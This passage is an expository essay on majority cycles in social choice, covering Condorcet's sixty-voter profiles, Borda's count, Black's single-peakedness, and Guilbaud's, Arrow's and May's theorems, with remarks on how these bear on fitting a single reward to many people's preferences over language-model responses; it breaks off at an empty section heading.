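# Condorcet winners, May's theorem and Kreweras's lottery: majority cycles and the learning of one reward from many people's preferences

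## Pairwise majorities and the cycle that Condorcet found in 1785

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a joint decision. One of its oldest findings is that majority preferences can form a cycle. A majority vote between two alternatives picks a winner unless the votes are tied, but a group that votes on three or more alternatives two at a time may find that a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Whichever of the three the group then picks, a majority would have preferred a particular one of the other two.

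The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and philosopher, described in a 1785 book how majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Later writers call this the Condorcet effect, the voting paradox or a majority cycle. It now also concerns the developers of language models, who ask many people which of two responses is better and then fit one numerical score, called a reward, to all the answers. Scores always rank the responses in a single order, which cannot agree with every majority when the majorities form a cycle.

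### Three voters

A ranking is one voter's order of the alternatives from best to worst, so ABC means A first, B second and C third. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings. The simplest profile with a cycle has three voters, whose rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB.

For each pair of alternatives, the majority relation shows which one more voters prefer. Here the first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x, so each of these three majorities has a margin of 1. A, B and C form a majority cycle, which is a sequence of alternatives in which each beats the next by majority and the last beats the first.

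Each voter has a consistent order of preference, and the cycle appears only because each majority is a different pair of voters. Any two majorities of the same electorate must share a voter, since together they add up to more than the whole. Somebody therefore prefers both A to B and B to C. That person is the first voter, who also prefers A to C, but the other two outvote her on that choice. No voter can belong to all three majorities, because her own ranking would then be circular.

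Suppose the third voter changes her ranking from CAB to ACB. A now beats both B and C by two votes to one. This makes A a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. An alternative's Borda score, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, is the total number of pairwise votes it receives against all the others. After the change, A has 4 (two against B and two against C), B has 3 and C has 2. Before the change, all three had 3, and neither the majorities nor the scores favored any alternative.

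### Condorcet's sixty voters

Condorcet arrived at the cycle by way of an objection to ordinary elections, in which each voter names only a favourite. In his example, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection* (2020), sixty voters choose among three candidates. A has 23 first places, B has 19 and C has 18, so A wins the usual count. Condorcet then filled in the voters' other preferences so that C beats A by 37 to 23 and beats B by 41 to 19. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, despite having the fewest first places. His remedy was to have voters rank all the candidates and to decide each pair by majority. Ramon Llull had already proposed this method in the thirteenth century, as Monjardet points out in *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"* (2005).

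A few pages later Condorcet kept the same first places and changed what lay beneath them. All 23 supporters of A now prefer B to C. Of B's 19 supporters, 17 prefer C to A and 2 prefer A to C. Of C's 18 supporters, 10 prefer A to B and 8 prefer B to A. (In Barnett's translation the 17 are "for B is better than C", which must be a slip, since all 19 put B first anyway and only a preference for C over A gives the total that follows.) Husset (1998), in *Démocratie et Mathématique*, sets out both examples as full rankings:

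| Ranking | Voters, first example | Voters, second example |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 23 |
| ACB | 23 | 0 |
| BAC | 0 | 2 |
| BCA | 19 | 17 |
| CAB | 2 | 10 |
| CBA | 16 | 8 |

The two electorates have the same first-choice counts, but the first has a clear pairwise winner and the second has a cycle. In the second, 23 + 10 = 33 voters prefer A to B, against 27 who prefer B to A. Similarly, 23 + 2 + 17 = 42 prefer B to C, against 18, and 17 + 10 + 8 = 35 prefer C to A, against 25. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives the same three counts and credits them to Condorcet's Essay, so the profile is Condorcet's own.

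The counts can be arranged in a table where each row lists the votes one alternative receives against each of the others. The sum of the row is that alternative's Borda score.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| B | 27 | – | 42 | 69 |
| C | 35 | 18 | – | 53 |

Among these sixty voters, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24, and C beats A by 10. Because the margins differ, the alternatives are no longer in identical positions, as they were with the three voters above. Condorcet's own method of resolving the cycle depends on that difference, and so does the lottery that Germain Kreweras later calculated from such margins.

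### Cycles and Condorcet winners

A majority cycle can exist even when there is a Condorcet winner, although people often use "there is a cycle" and "there is no Condorcet winner" as if they meant the same thing. The two are equivalent when there are three alternatives and no tied votes. With four alternatives, one can beat each of the other three while those three form a cycle.

Suppose the sixty voters also rank a fourth alternative, D, without changing their order of A, B and C. If 31 voters put D first and 29 put it last, D beats each of the others by 31 to 29 and is a Condorcet winner, but the cycle among A, B and C remains. If the group only needs to pick one alternative, it can pick D and ignore the cycle, but the pairwise majorities still don't give it a full order from first to last.

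If there is no Condorcet winner and no pairwise vote is tied, there must be a majority cycle. Every alternative then loses to some other, so we can start at any alternative and repeatedly move to one that beats it. Because the number of alternatives is finite, this path eventually returns to one it has already visited. The part of the path between the two visits, read backwards, is a majority cycle.

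Condorcet himself did not distinguish between having a Condorcet winner and having no cycle. He wrote that contradictory majorities cannot arise when one candidate has more than half of the first places. This is true for three candidates but not for four, since all sixty voters could put D first and the majorities among the other three could still form a cycle.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) distinguish between the presence of a majority cycle and the lack of a Condorcet winner. A single reward can reproduce people's majority preferences among a model's responses only if those preferences contain no cycle. When developers train a model directly on pairwise preferences, the ideal result is one fixed response if there is a Condorcet winner and a mixture of several if there isn't.

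Without ties, any majority cycle of four or more alternatives includes three that form a cycle themselves. Suppose x₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats x₃, and so on until the last alternative beats x₁. If x₃ beats x₁, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a cycle of three. If x₁ beats x₃, removing x₂ leaves a cycle with one fewer alternative. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three. So, as Monjardet recalls, a majority relation without ties is a proper order if and only if it has no three-cycle, and anyone looking for cycles in such data need only check the triples.

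The condition about ties matters because, when ties occur, there can be a cycle of four without a cycle of three. Four voters with the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each by three to one, while A ties with C and B ties with D.

### What Condorcet thought a vote was for

Condorcet saw an election as an attempt to find the correct answer rather than a compromise between tastes, so he did not read the cycle as a sign that the group has no will of its own. His 1785 *Essai sur l'application de l'analyse à la probabilité des décisions* is mostly about the chance that juries and assemblies reach correct decisions. He supposed that one candidate really is the best for society and another the second best, and that voters report honest but fallible judgements about this. For most of the analysis, as Barnett notes, he also assumed that voters have equal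 insight and do not influence one another. An election then resembles a measurement by many imperfect observers, and the best voting rule is the one most likely to find the true order.

Young illustrates the reasoning with two alternatives, a and b. Of a hundred voters, 55 choose a and 45 choose b, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. This result is about 58 times as probable if a is better than if b is, since (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58, so the majority's choice is the one to believe.

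For three alternatives, let p be the chance that a voter judges any given pair correctly, with p above one half, and suppose that all these judgements are independent. The sixty voters cast 180 pairwise votes in all. If the true order is ABC, then the correct votes are the 33 for A over B, the 42 for B over C and the 25 for A over C, which makes 100. The probability of the whole result is then proportional to p¹⁰⁰(1 − p)⁸⁰. The same sum for each of the six possible orders gives:

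| Supposed true order | Votes that agree with it |
|---|---|
| BCA | 104 |
| ABC | 100 |
| BAC | 94 |
| CAB | 86 |
| CBA | 80 |
| ACB | 76 |

The more votes agree with an order, the more probable the result is under that order, so BCA is the best estimate whatever the value of p. The estimate's reliability, however, depends on p. At p = 0.6, the votes are about five times as probable under BCA as under ABC, which is some evidence for BCA, but much weaker than the ratio of 58 in the simpler example.

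BCA agrees with the majorities for B over C and for C over A, and reverses the one for A over B, which is the narrowest. This is Condorcet's repair for three candidates, which reverses the weakest majority in the cycle. In any such cycle, every order must contradict at least one majority. Contradicting a majority reduces the number of votes that agree with the order by that majority's margin, so reversing only the narrowest majority loses the fewest agreeing votes.

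The assumption that voters judge the three pairs independently fits the ballots poorly. Such a voter would give circular answers with probability p(1 − p), which is 24 per cent at p = 0.6, but Condorcet's voters submit rankings, which cannot be circular. Young treats independence as a simplification that makes the calculation possible. That seems fair, but the exact odds are less reliable than the order of the six estimates.

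### Four candidates and more

Condorcet meant his repair to work for any number of candidates, but his text is puzzling because it gives the rule in two versions. In the body of the Essay, he collects the propositions that have a majority ("A is better than B" and so on) and, if they contradict one another, deletes those with the smallest majorities one at a time and adopts what remains. In the preface, he starts with the proposition that has the largest majority, adds the next largest, and so on, and declares the result as soon as the propositions form one. For the sixty voters, both versions give B, C, A.

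Both versions have a problem if we add a fourth candidate, E, whom 29 of the sixty voters put first and 31 put last. E loses to each of the others by 31 to 29. Followed literally, the first version removes the smallest majorities first, so all three propositions about E are struck out before A over B, even though they aren't part of the cycle. The remaining propositions don't give E a place in the ranking. The second version starts with B over C and then C over A, which still leaves E unplaced. The next largest majority is A over B, which completes the cycle, and Condorcet gives no instruction to skip it.

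He also left no worked example of the step, as Barnett observes, so scholars have had to guess what he meant. Guilbaud in 1952 and Young in the 1980s concluded that he wanted the order that agrees with the most pairwise votes. For the enlarged profile that order is BCAE, and finding it takes no new idea beyond the calculation for three candidates. But this reading is reconstructed from his purpose and is hard to derive from his words. Monjardet, who accepts it, concedes that the text allows several procedures and that for some profiles none of them produces the order with the most agreement. Young thinks that Condorcet became confused, which would be understandable because the number of cases grows quickly. Three candidates give three pairs and 8 possible sets of majority results, of which 6 are orders. Five candidates give ten pairs and 1,024 sets, of which 120 are orders.

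### Borda's points

Condorcet had a rival in the Academy of Sciences, Jean-Charles de Borda, who worked on mechanics, hydraulics and optics and helped to develop the metric system. According to Young, Borda read the Academy a paper on elections in 1770. It came out in 1784, in the Academy's volume for 1781.

Borda's complaint was much the same as Condorcet's. In his example, which Barnett translates, 21 voters give A 8 first places, B 7 and C 6, but 13 voters prefer B to A, and 13 prefer C to A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either. He proposed that voters rank the candidates, giving 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. C then gets 47 points, B 42 and A 37, the reverse of the order by first places.

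Borda also proved that these points amount to a count of pairwise votes. A candidate ranked above two others on a ballot gets two pairwise votes and 3 points, and one ranked above a single other gets one vote and 2 points. Each ballot always gives a candidate one more point than pairwise votes, so with 21 ballots the pairwise totals are 26, 21 and 16, each 21 below the points. Borda preferred the points because voting separately on every pair becomes laborious when there are many candidates.

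Both methods start from the same table of pairwise votes. Borda's method adds up each row. Condorcet's uses only the winner of each pair, unless the winners form a cycle, in which case it also uses the sizes of the majorities. For the sixty voters, Borda's order is B, A, C and Condorcet's is B, C, A. If A, B and C were responses from a language model and each of the sixty voters compared every pair, a single reward fitted to their answers in the standard way would rank the responses in Borda's order.

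Condorcet attacked Borda's method in the Essay without naming Borda. Young reproduces his counterexample, in which 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and beats Jack by 60 to 21. Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Peter is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda scores are 109 for Paul and 101 for Peter, because Paul does better against Jack. Condorcet thought this absurd because he believed that what voters think of Jack has no bearing on whether Peter is better than Paul.

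The argument is strong if the aim of an election is to respect majorities, but weaker if the aim is, as Condorcet thought, to find the best candidate. Young noted in his 1988 article *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the majority winner is not always the candidate most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. In the example of Peter, Paul and Jack, the two orders that put Peter first agree with 170 and 113 pairwise votes, and the two that put Paul first agree with 169 and 130. The most probable order therefore puts Peter first, but by only one vote, while Paul's second order does far better than Peter's. If all six orders were equally likely before the vote, Paul is more likely to be the best candidate when each voter is right about a pair less than roughly 51.5 per cent of the time, and Peter is above that level. So votes about Jack do carry information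 about Paul when the direct comparison is close and the voters are poor judges.

The dispute does not affect the choice of a winner in the sixty-voter profile. The two orders with B on top have 104 and 94 agreeing votes, against 100 and 76 for the orders with A on top and 86 and 80 for those with C on top, so B is the most probable best alternative at every p above one half. But 33 of the 60 voters prefer A to B, and if votes are preferences to be respected, with no true order behind them, there is no reason to call those 33 voters mistaken.

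### A book that few people read

Almost no one built on the Essay for more than a century and a half. Monjardet names a handful of early readers, among them Daunou and Lhuilier, who worked on voting procedures around 1800. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand found the book unreadable. Isaac Todhunter gave it a whole chapter in his 1865 history of probability, but passed over the contradictory majorities as results "of too little value to detain us any longer". Monjardet credits the mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud with reading the Essay afresh and reviving discussion of it in Paris in 1952, a year after Kenneth Arrow published *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

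## Black, Arrow and Guilbaud, 1948 to 1952: when majorities form an order, and why other pairwise rules do not escape

The Scottish economist Duncan Black rediscovered majority cycles in the 1940s without having heard of Condorcet. In *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, Black (1987) recalls that when he first tried to publish his work, in 1947, he didn't know that the theory had a history. He was looking for a way to avoid cycles, and according to the chapter *Black's Single-Peakedness Condition*, the answer came to him in a flash of insight. It concerns alternatives that lie along a line, such as amounts of money or positions from left to right. Black showed in 1948 that if all voters' preferences fit the line in a certain way, there is a Condorcet winner.

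### Voters on a line

Guilbaud's *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation* (1952) explains Black's result with the example of a committee choosing a budget of 1,000 (A), 1,500 (B), 2,000 (C) or 3,000 (D). A voter's preferences are single-peaked if, as she moves away from her favourite in either direction, she likes each amount less than the one before. The definition does not restrict how she compares an amount below her favourite with one above it. A voter whose favourite is B must prefer C to D, since C lies between B and D, but she may rank A second, third or last. Of the 24 rankings of the four budgets, 8 are single-peaked, and for n alternatives there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings.

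The median voter is the one in the middle when we arrange the voters from left to right by their favourites. Black's theorem is that if the number of voters is odd and all their preferences are single-peaked on the same line, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Call this favourite M, and let X be any alternative to its left. The median voter prefers M to X. So does every voter after her, because their favourites are at M or to its right, and their preference falls as we move left from there through M to X. The median voter and those after her make up more than half of the voters, so M beats X. By the same argument with left and right exchanged, M beats everything to its right.

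Here is a committee of five:

| Voter | Favourite | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | ABCD |
| 2 | B | BCDA |
| 3 | C | CBAD |
| 4 | D | DCBA |
| 5 | D | DCBA |

The third voter is the median. Her favourite, C, beats A by 4 to 1 and both B and D by 3 to 2. D has the most first-place votes but loses to both B and C.

The majorities also give a full order. B beats A by 4 to 1 and D by 3 to 2, and D beats A by 3 to 2, so the committee's ranking is CBDA, which none of its members holds. When an odd number of voters have single-peaked rankings, their majorities always form an order. If we keep only three alternatives, the shortened rankings are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two and they cannot form a cycle. A majority relation with no ties and no three-cycle is an order. Guilbaud shows that this order is single-peaked on the same line. With an even number of voters there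 may be ties, and he suggests giving the president a casting vote to break them.

Black's theorem explains why C won Condorcet's first election with sixty voters despite having the fewest first places. Nobody ranked C last, so all the rankings are single-peaked on a line with C between A and B. Counting from A's end, the first 23 voters favour A, the next 18 favour C and the last 19 favour B, so the two middle voters, the 30th and 31st, both favour C.

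No arrangement of A, B and C on a line makes the three voters' rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, all single-peaked. With three alternatives, a ranking is single-peaked unless it puts the middle alternative last. CAB does this if B is in the middle, BCA does if A is, and ABC does if C is.

In Condorcet's second election, the one with the cycle, the line that fits the most voters has B in the middle. Only the ten voters with the ranking CAB then break the condition, so 50 of the 60 are single-peaked, yet the majorities still form a cycle. Niemi found in simulations that majorities among three alternatives are more likely to form an order when more of the voters are single-peaked, and Feld and Grofman offer a theoretical explanation for this in *Partial single peakedness*.

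Black's condition is most plausible when the group is choosing a single quantity. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that his conclusion does not extend to elections where candidates differ in more than one dimension. One voter may want a larger budget and lower fuel taxes, while another wants a larger budget and higher fuel taxes, and there may be no way to order the candidates along a single line that fits every voter's preferences.

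### The condition on triples

In the 1960s, Ward, Sen and others identified a weaker condition that prevents majority cycles. Monjardet (2007), in *Condorcet Domains and Distributive Lattices*, states that any three alternatives must include one that no voter ranks first of the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. If the voters' rankings meet this condition, there is no majority cycle, however many voters hold each ranking. If they don't, some numbers of voters holding those rankings will produce a cycle.

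To see why, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any two majorities share a voter, so each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB must have at least one voter. A cycle in the opposite direction requires voters with ACB, CBA and BAC. Both cycles are therefore impossible if the electorate lacks at least one ranking from each group of three. This is the same as the condition above, because a ranking from one group and a ranking from the other have exactly one alternative in the same place. If nobody holds ABC or CBA, for example, nobody ranks B second.

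When three alternatives lie on a line, single-peaked preferences are those that never rank the middle one last. Majorities also cannot cycle if nobody ranks the middle one first, as when a town must choose among three sites along a road for a rubbish dump and every resident wants it as far from home as possible. The same holds if everybody ranks a particular alternative either first or last, so that it is never second.

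The condition is still demanding. Johnson conjectured in 1978 that no set of rankings meeting it can be larger than the single-peaked set. Kim and Roush disproved this in 1980, but the gain in size is small. With four alternatives, the largest set that meets the condition has 9 of the 24 rankings, against 8 for the single-peaked set. With six, it has 45 of the 720, against 32. But an electorate can violate the condition without having a cycle. If 58 voters rank ABC, one ranks BCA and one ranks CAB, the 58 decide every pair.

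### Arrow's theorem

If we cannot count on the voters to have suitable preferences, we can look for a better rule. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, asked in 1951 whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a few modest requirements. In the form now usual, they are:

- The rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- The result is a ranking, which means that it compares every pair and is transitive. If the group ranks x above y and y above z, it also ranks x above z.
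- If every voter prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y. This is the Pareto condition.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a voter whose preferences the group always follows.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five requirements when there are at least three alternatives.

Pairwise majority voting obeys independence, since each contest counts only the voters' preferences between its two alternatives. It also satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator. A majority cycle violates transitivity, because majorities of the sixty voters put A above B and B above C, but C above A.

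Borda's scores, by contrast, always give a transitive order but violate independence. Among the sixty voters, B has a score of 69 and A has 58. Suppose the 23 voters who rank the candidates ABC switch to ACB. No voter has changed her mind about A and B, but B loses 23 votes against C, so its score falls to 46 and A moves ahead of it. Condorcet had objected to this, complaining that opinions about Jack could decide between Peter and Paul.

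### Guilbaud goes back to the Essay

Arrow lectured on his work in Paris on 9 June 1952, at an institute where Guilbaud was one of the two assistant heads. The journal *Économie appliquée* printed the lecture later that year in the same issue as Guilbaud's article. Arrow's book had mentioned the "well-known paradox of voting" and credited it to E. J. Nanson, who wrote about elections in Melbourne in the 1880s. Guilbaud pointed out that Nanson had taken it from Condorcet and added nothing to its meaning.

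Guilbaud reproduced both of Condorcet's sixty-voter elections and named the cycle the "Condorcet effect". He also separated the cycle from Condorcet's theory of juries, whose assumptions about chance he considered the suspect part of the book. The problem remains even without the idea that voters are looking for a true answer. Guilbaud found this point in Lacroix, a French mathematician who wrote in 1816 that even if a vote is only a way to end a debate by following the majority, it is still hard to determine what the majority wants.

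The article had a lasting effect in France. According to Monjardet, Guilbaud founded a research group in Paris to do "social mathematics" in Condorcet's manner, and he encouraged the philosopher Gilles Granger to study Condorcet, which led to Granger's 1956 book. Arrow called the article a remarkable exposition in the second edition of his book. But Guilbaud's colleagues published almost entirely in French, and their work was slow to reach readers abroad.

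### Any list of winning coalitions

Guilbaud also asked whether majority rule itself caused the cycle. He kept Condorcet's procedure of deciding each pair separately, but replaced "more than half" with any list of winning coalitions (sets of voters). The group ranks x above y if the voters who prefer x to y form a winning coalition. A winning coalition must still win when more voters join it, but the list is otherwise unrestricted. It can give some members extra votes or the chair a casting vote. Unlike the rules in May's theorem of the same year, it need not treat voters equally.

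Some lists of winning coalitions can't be produced by any system of weighted votes. In Guilbaud's example of a committee of seven, the winning coalitions are the trios 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356, together with every coalition that contains one of them. Each member belongs to three of the seven trios. If the members had weights, the average trio would therefore hold three sevenths of the total. At least one trio would hold three sevenths or less and would lose to the other four members, although it is supposed to win.

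A cycle can arise whenever three winning coalitions have no member in common. Call them U, V and W. Every voter is then outside at least one of them, so we can give each voter a ranking as follows:

- Voters outside W rank ABC.
- Of the rest, those outside U rank BCA.
- The remaining voters, who are outside V, rank CAB.

All members of U now prefer A to B, because only the voters who rank BCA prefer B to A, and they are outside U. Similarly, all members of V prefer B to C and all members of W prefer C to A. Each of these coalitions wins, so the group's preferences form a cycle, although every voter has a consistent ranking. In the committee of seven, we can take 123, 145 and 246 as U, V and W. Members 1, 3, 5 and 7 then rank ABC, members 4 and 6 rank BCA, and member 2 ranks CAB.

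Now suppose the rule must always produce a complete order of three or more alternatives. Whenever the voters split into two sides over a pair, exactly one side must win, because the pair would be undecided if neither did and each alternative would be above the other if both did. Guilbaud's theorem is that the only lists that meet this requirement and never produce a cycle are dictatorships.

The proof starts with two winning coalitions, U and V. If the voters who belong to both did not form a winning coalition, everybody else would. U, V and this third group would then be three winning coalitions with no member in common, and a cycle could arise. So the voters shared by any two winning coalitions must also form a winning coalition. Intersecting all the winning coalitions one after another therefore leaves a winning coalition, M. It has at least one member, since a coalition of nobody loses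 to the whole electorate.

For any member of M, either she wins alone or everybody else wins without her. The others cannot win without her, because M is part of every winning coalition. She therefore wins alone, so M contains only her. A coalition wins exactly when it includes her, which makes her a dictator.

Guilbaud's theorem is closely related to Arrow's. Monjardet explains that if a rule always yields a strict ranking and obeys independence and the Pareto condition, it must decide every pair of alternatives by the same list of winning coalitions. Guilbaud's argument then shows that the rule is a dictatorship. Guilbaud adds to Arrow's result by showing how cycles arise. A pairwise rule can cycle when three winning coalitions, whatever their size, have no member in common.

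### Linked questions and added scores

Guilbaud's argument applies to rankings and to any other set of yes-or-no questions whose answers constrain one another. Suppose a board of three can afford two of three projects. Each member approves a different pair, so each project gets two of the three votes and the board approves all three, one more than it can afford. Eckert and Monjardet (2010), in *Guilbaud's 1952 theorem on the logical problem of aggregation*, see this as anticipating judgment aggregation, the later study of how groups combine opinions on connected questions.

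Guilbaud concludes that such contradictions arise when some combinations of projects are impossible, because members vote on each question separately, without taking this into account. If the board could afford any combination, its members could disagree as much as they liked and the majority's choices would never conflict. This corrects his initial description of the cycle as a symptom of deep social division.

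Some economists of the time, among them Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, wanted to build the collective ranking from numbers instead. Each person would have a numerical index of satisfaction with each alternative, and a formula would combine these indices separately for each alternative. They also wanted each person's numbers to express only a ranking. Guilbaud showed that these two aims conflict. In his example, the first person gives A, B and C the numbers 0, 1 and 3, the second gives them 1, 2 and 0, and the third gives them 4, 1 and 3. The totals are 5, 4 and 6, so A comes ahead of B. Changing the first person's numbers to 0, 3 and 4 leaves that person's ranking the same, but the totals become 5, 6 and 7, so B comes ahead of A.

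If the numbers stand only for rankings, adding them can support only conclusions that everyone already agrees on. Guilbaud notes that examiners can add marks because they use a common scale and intend the distances between marks to mean something.

### What two-thirds and unanimity rules gain and lose

A group that gives up the demand for a complete ranking can avoid cycles without a dictator. The usual way is to require more than a simple majority. Black (1987), in *The Decisions of a Committee Using a Special Majority*, mentions thresholds of three-fourths and four-fifths, and notes that company law and sometimes the rules for amending a constitution call for such majorities. With the sixty voters, raising the threshold has these effects:

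| Votes needed | Pairs decided |
|---|---|
| 31 to 33 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| 34 or 35 | B over C, C over A |
| 36 to 42 | B over C |
| 43 to 60 | None |

A threshold of 34 breaks the cycle, but it leaves A and B undecided even though B beats C and C beats A. A two-thirds rule requires 40 votes and decides only that B is above C. The group can then discard C but cannot choose between A and B. We cannot treat the undecided pairs as ties, since A would then be level with both B and C while B was above C.

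A two-thirds rule doesn't always prevent cycles. In the original example with three voters, each majority has exactly two thirds of the votes, so the threshold must be more than two thirds to rule out that cycle. Such a threshold rules out every cycle among three alternatives. In a cycle, each of the three majorities would leave out less than a third of the voters, so together they couldn't leave out everyone. Some voter would belong to all three, and her own ranking would have to be circular, which is impossible.

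With four alternatives, the threshold must be higher, because the earlier cycle of four, from voters with the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, has majorities of 75 per cent. By the same reasoning, a threshold above (m − 1)/m rules out every cycle among m alternatives. For ten alternatives, this means more than 90 per cent.

Unanimity rules out cycles for any number of alternatives, because the group accepts only the preferences that all its members share. But one dissenting voter can leave a pair undecided, and Guilbaud objects that such a partial order is not enough to guide action. A group could also let a few members decide whenever they agree, and ignore everyone else. This avoids cycles too, and it decides more pairs as the number of privileged members shrinks, but it decides every pair only when one member remains, as Guilbaud's theorem implies.

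Caplin and Nalebuff give conditions on voters' preferences that make the mean voter's favourite unbeatable under a 64 per cent majority rule, even when the alternatives differ in several dimensions. Without such conditions, a 64 per cent rule can produce a cycle with only three voters.

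## May's theorem of 1952 and his experiment on circular preferences

Guilbaud's winning coalitions could favour particular voters. The American mathematician Kenneth O. May instead considered rules that treat all voters and both alternatives equally. His paper *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) shows that simple majority voting is the only such rule that also meets one further condition. May taught at Carleton College in Minnesota and was one of the first reviewers of Arrow's book, according to Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*. Robert May, who published a result on the probability of cycles in 1971, is a different author.

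### The theorem and its proof

Suppose n voters choose between two alternatives, x and y. Voter i's vote, Dᵢ, is 1 if she prefers x, −1 if she prefers y and 0 if she is indifferent. A rule f turns the n votes into a result, f(D₁, …, Dₙ), which is 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins and 0 if they tie. Let N(1) and N(−1) be the numbers of votes for x and for y. Simple majority voting returns 1 if N(1) is larger, −1 if N(−1) is larger and 0 if they are equal.

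Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out May's four conditions in this notation:

- Decisiveness: the rule returns exactly one result for every possible list of votes.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the voters exchange votes among themselves.
- Neutrality: reversing every vote reverses the result, so f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is 0 or 1, and one voter raises her vote while the others keep theirs, the new result is 1.

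May's theorem is that simple majority voting meets all four conditions and no other rule does.

Majority voting meets these conditions. It always gives one result, which depends only on the two counts. Reversing every vote swaps the counts and so reverses the result. If one voter shifts towards x, the difference between the counts moves in x's favour, so a tie becomes a win for x and x keeps any existing win.

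To prove that no other rule works, take any rule that meets the conditions. By anonymity, only the number of votes of each kind matters, because two lists with the same numbers are rearrangements of each other.

Next, suppose that x and y have equally many votes but the rule returns 1. If we reverse every vote, neutrality requires the result to be −1. But the reversed list has the same counts as the original, so the result must still be 1. This is a contradiction, so the rule cannot return 1. The same argument excludes −1, so the result must be a tie.

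Now suppose x leads by one vote. If one of its supporters became indifferent, the counts would be equal and the result would be 0. If she then switched back to x, positive responsiveness would make the result 1. Next, suppose x wins whenever it leads by m votes. If x leads by m + 1 and one supporter becomes indifferent, x still leads by m and wins. When she switches back, x still wins by positive responsiveness. By induction x wins with any lead, and by neutrality so does y.

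The proof uses indifferent voters, but the theorem also holds if every voter must prefer one alternative to the other. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) credits Hervé Moulin with showing this in 1988. For example, if sixty voters split 30 to 30 between A and B, the result is a tie. If one supporter of B switches to A, A must win by 31 to 29. Two more switches give the 33 to 27 split in Condorcet's profile, and A must still win.

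### Four rules that each break one condition

None of the four conditions follows from the other three. Hansen shows this with a rule for each condition that breaks it and meets the rest:

| Rule | Condition broken | How it breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, but a tied vote returns both 1 and −1 | Decisiveness | One list of votes has two results |
| Majority voting, but voter 1's vote counts twice | Anonymity | If one voter supports x, another supports y and the rest are indifferent, voter 1 gets her way |
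| x wins if it has more than twice as many votes as y, ties if it has exactly twice as many, and otherwise loses | Neutrality | y wins whether the vote is 33 to 27 for x or for y |
| An alternative wins only if everyone votes for it, and otherwise there is a tie | Positive responsiveness | A change from 30–30 to 31–29 leaves the tie in place |

May published a stronger result in 1953. Gammie explains in *May's Theorem* that however we divide the conditions into two groups, some rule meets every condition in one group and breaks every condition in the other. For example, a rule that follows voter 1 and ignores everyone else is decisive and neutral but breaks the other two conditions. It breaks positive responsiveness because nobody else can end the tie when voter 1 is indifferent.

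Positive responsiveness is a demanding condition because it lets a single vote break a tie in an electorate of any size. Horan and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, monotonicity, under which changing a vote in favor of x never hurts x. The unanimity rule in the table meets this condition, as does a rule that always declares a tie. Majority voting is then one of several possible rules, but it produces the fewest ties. Any anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule must declare a tie when the vote counts are equal, so an alternative that gains votes from there must at least tie, and majority voting makes it the sole winner.

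### From one pair to three alternatives

May thought his theorem also covered choices among more than two alternatives. He wrote that the problem "reduces to the case of two alternatives", because the group's preferences between pairs determine all its choices. Arrow replied in the 1963 edition of his book that this holds only if the pairwise choices are transitive. When they form a cycle, as with the sixty voters, May's theorem determines the choice from each pair but not from all three alternatives.

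We can still apply May's conditions to each pair separately, as Amartya Sen did in 1970. For this we need a broader form of neutrality. If every voter compares x with y in one profile just as she compares z with w in another, the group must treat the two pairs alike. Gammie points out that this implies Arrow's independence condition, which is the case where the two pairs are the same. The conditions then conflict with transitivity whenever there are at least three voters and three alternatives:

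1. By neutrality, the group's preference between any two alternatives depends only on how the voters compare those two. We can therefore treat each pair as a separate election.
2. By May's theorem, the majority must decide each of these elections.
3. If three voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, these majorities form a cycle, so the group's preferences are not transitive. No rule therefore meets all the conditions.

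The proof also covers larger cases, because extra voters can be indifferent among all the alternatives and extra alternatives can go at the bottom of every ranking. Sen's version of May's theorem gives the first two steps, and Gammie wrote it out in a form that a computer can check line by line.

If we drop any one of the conditions, some rule meets the rest:

- Without transitivity, the group can use pairwise majority voting.
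- Without positive responsiveness, it can declare all the alternatives tied.
- Without neutrality, it can adopt a fixed order, such as ABC, and ignore the votes.
- Without anonymity, it can follow voter 1, let voter 2 settle the pairs on which voter 1 is indifferent, and so on.

This proof is much shorter than Arrow's or Guilbaud's because its conditions are stronger. Anonymity rules out weighted votes and a chair's casting vote from the start, whereas Guilbaud had to show that such devices cannot prevent cycles.

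### When there is a Condorcet winner

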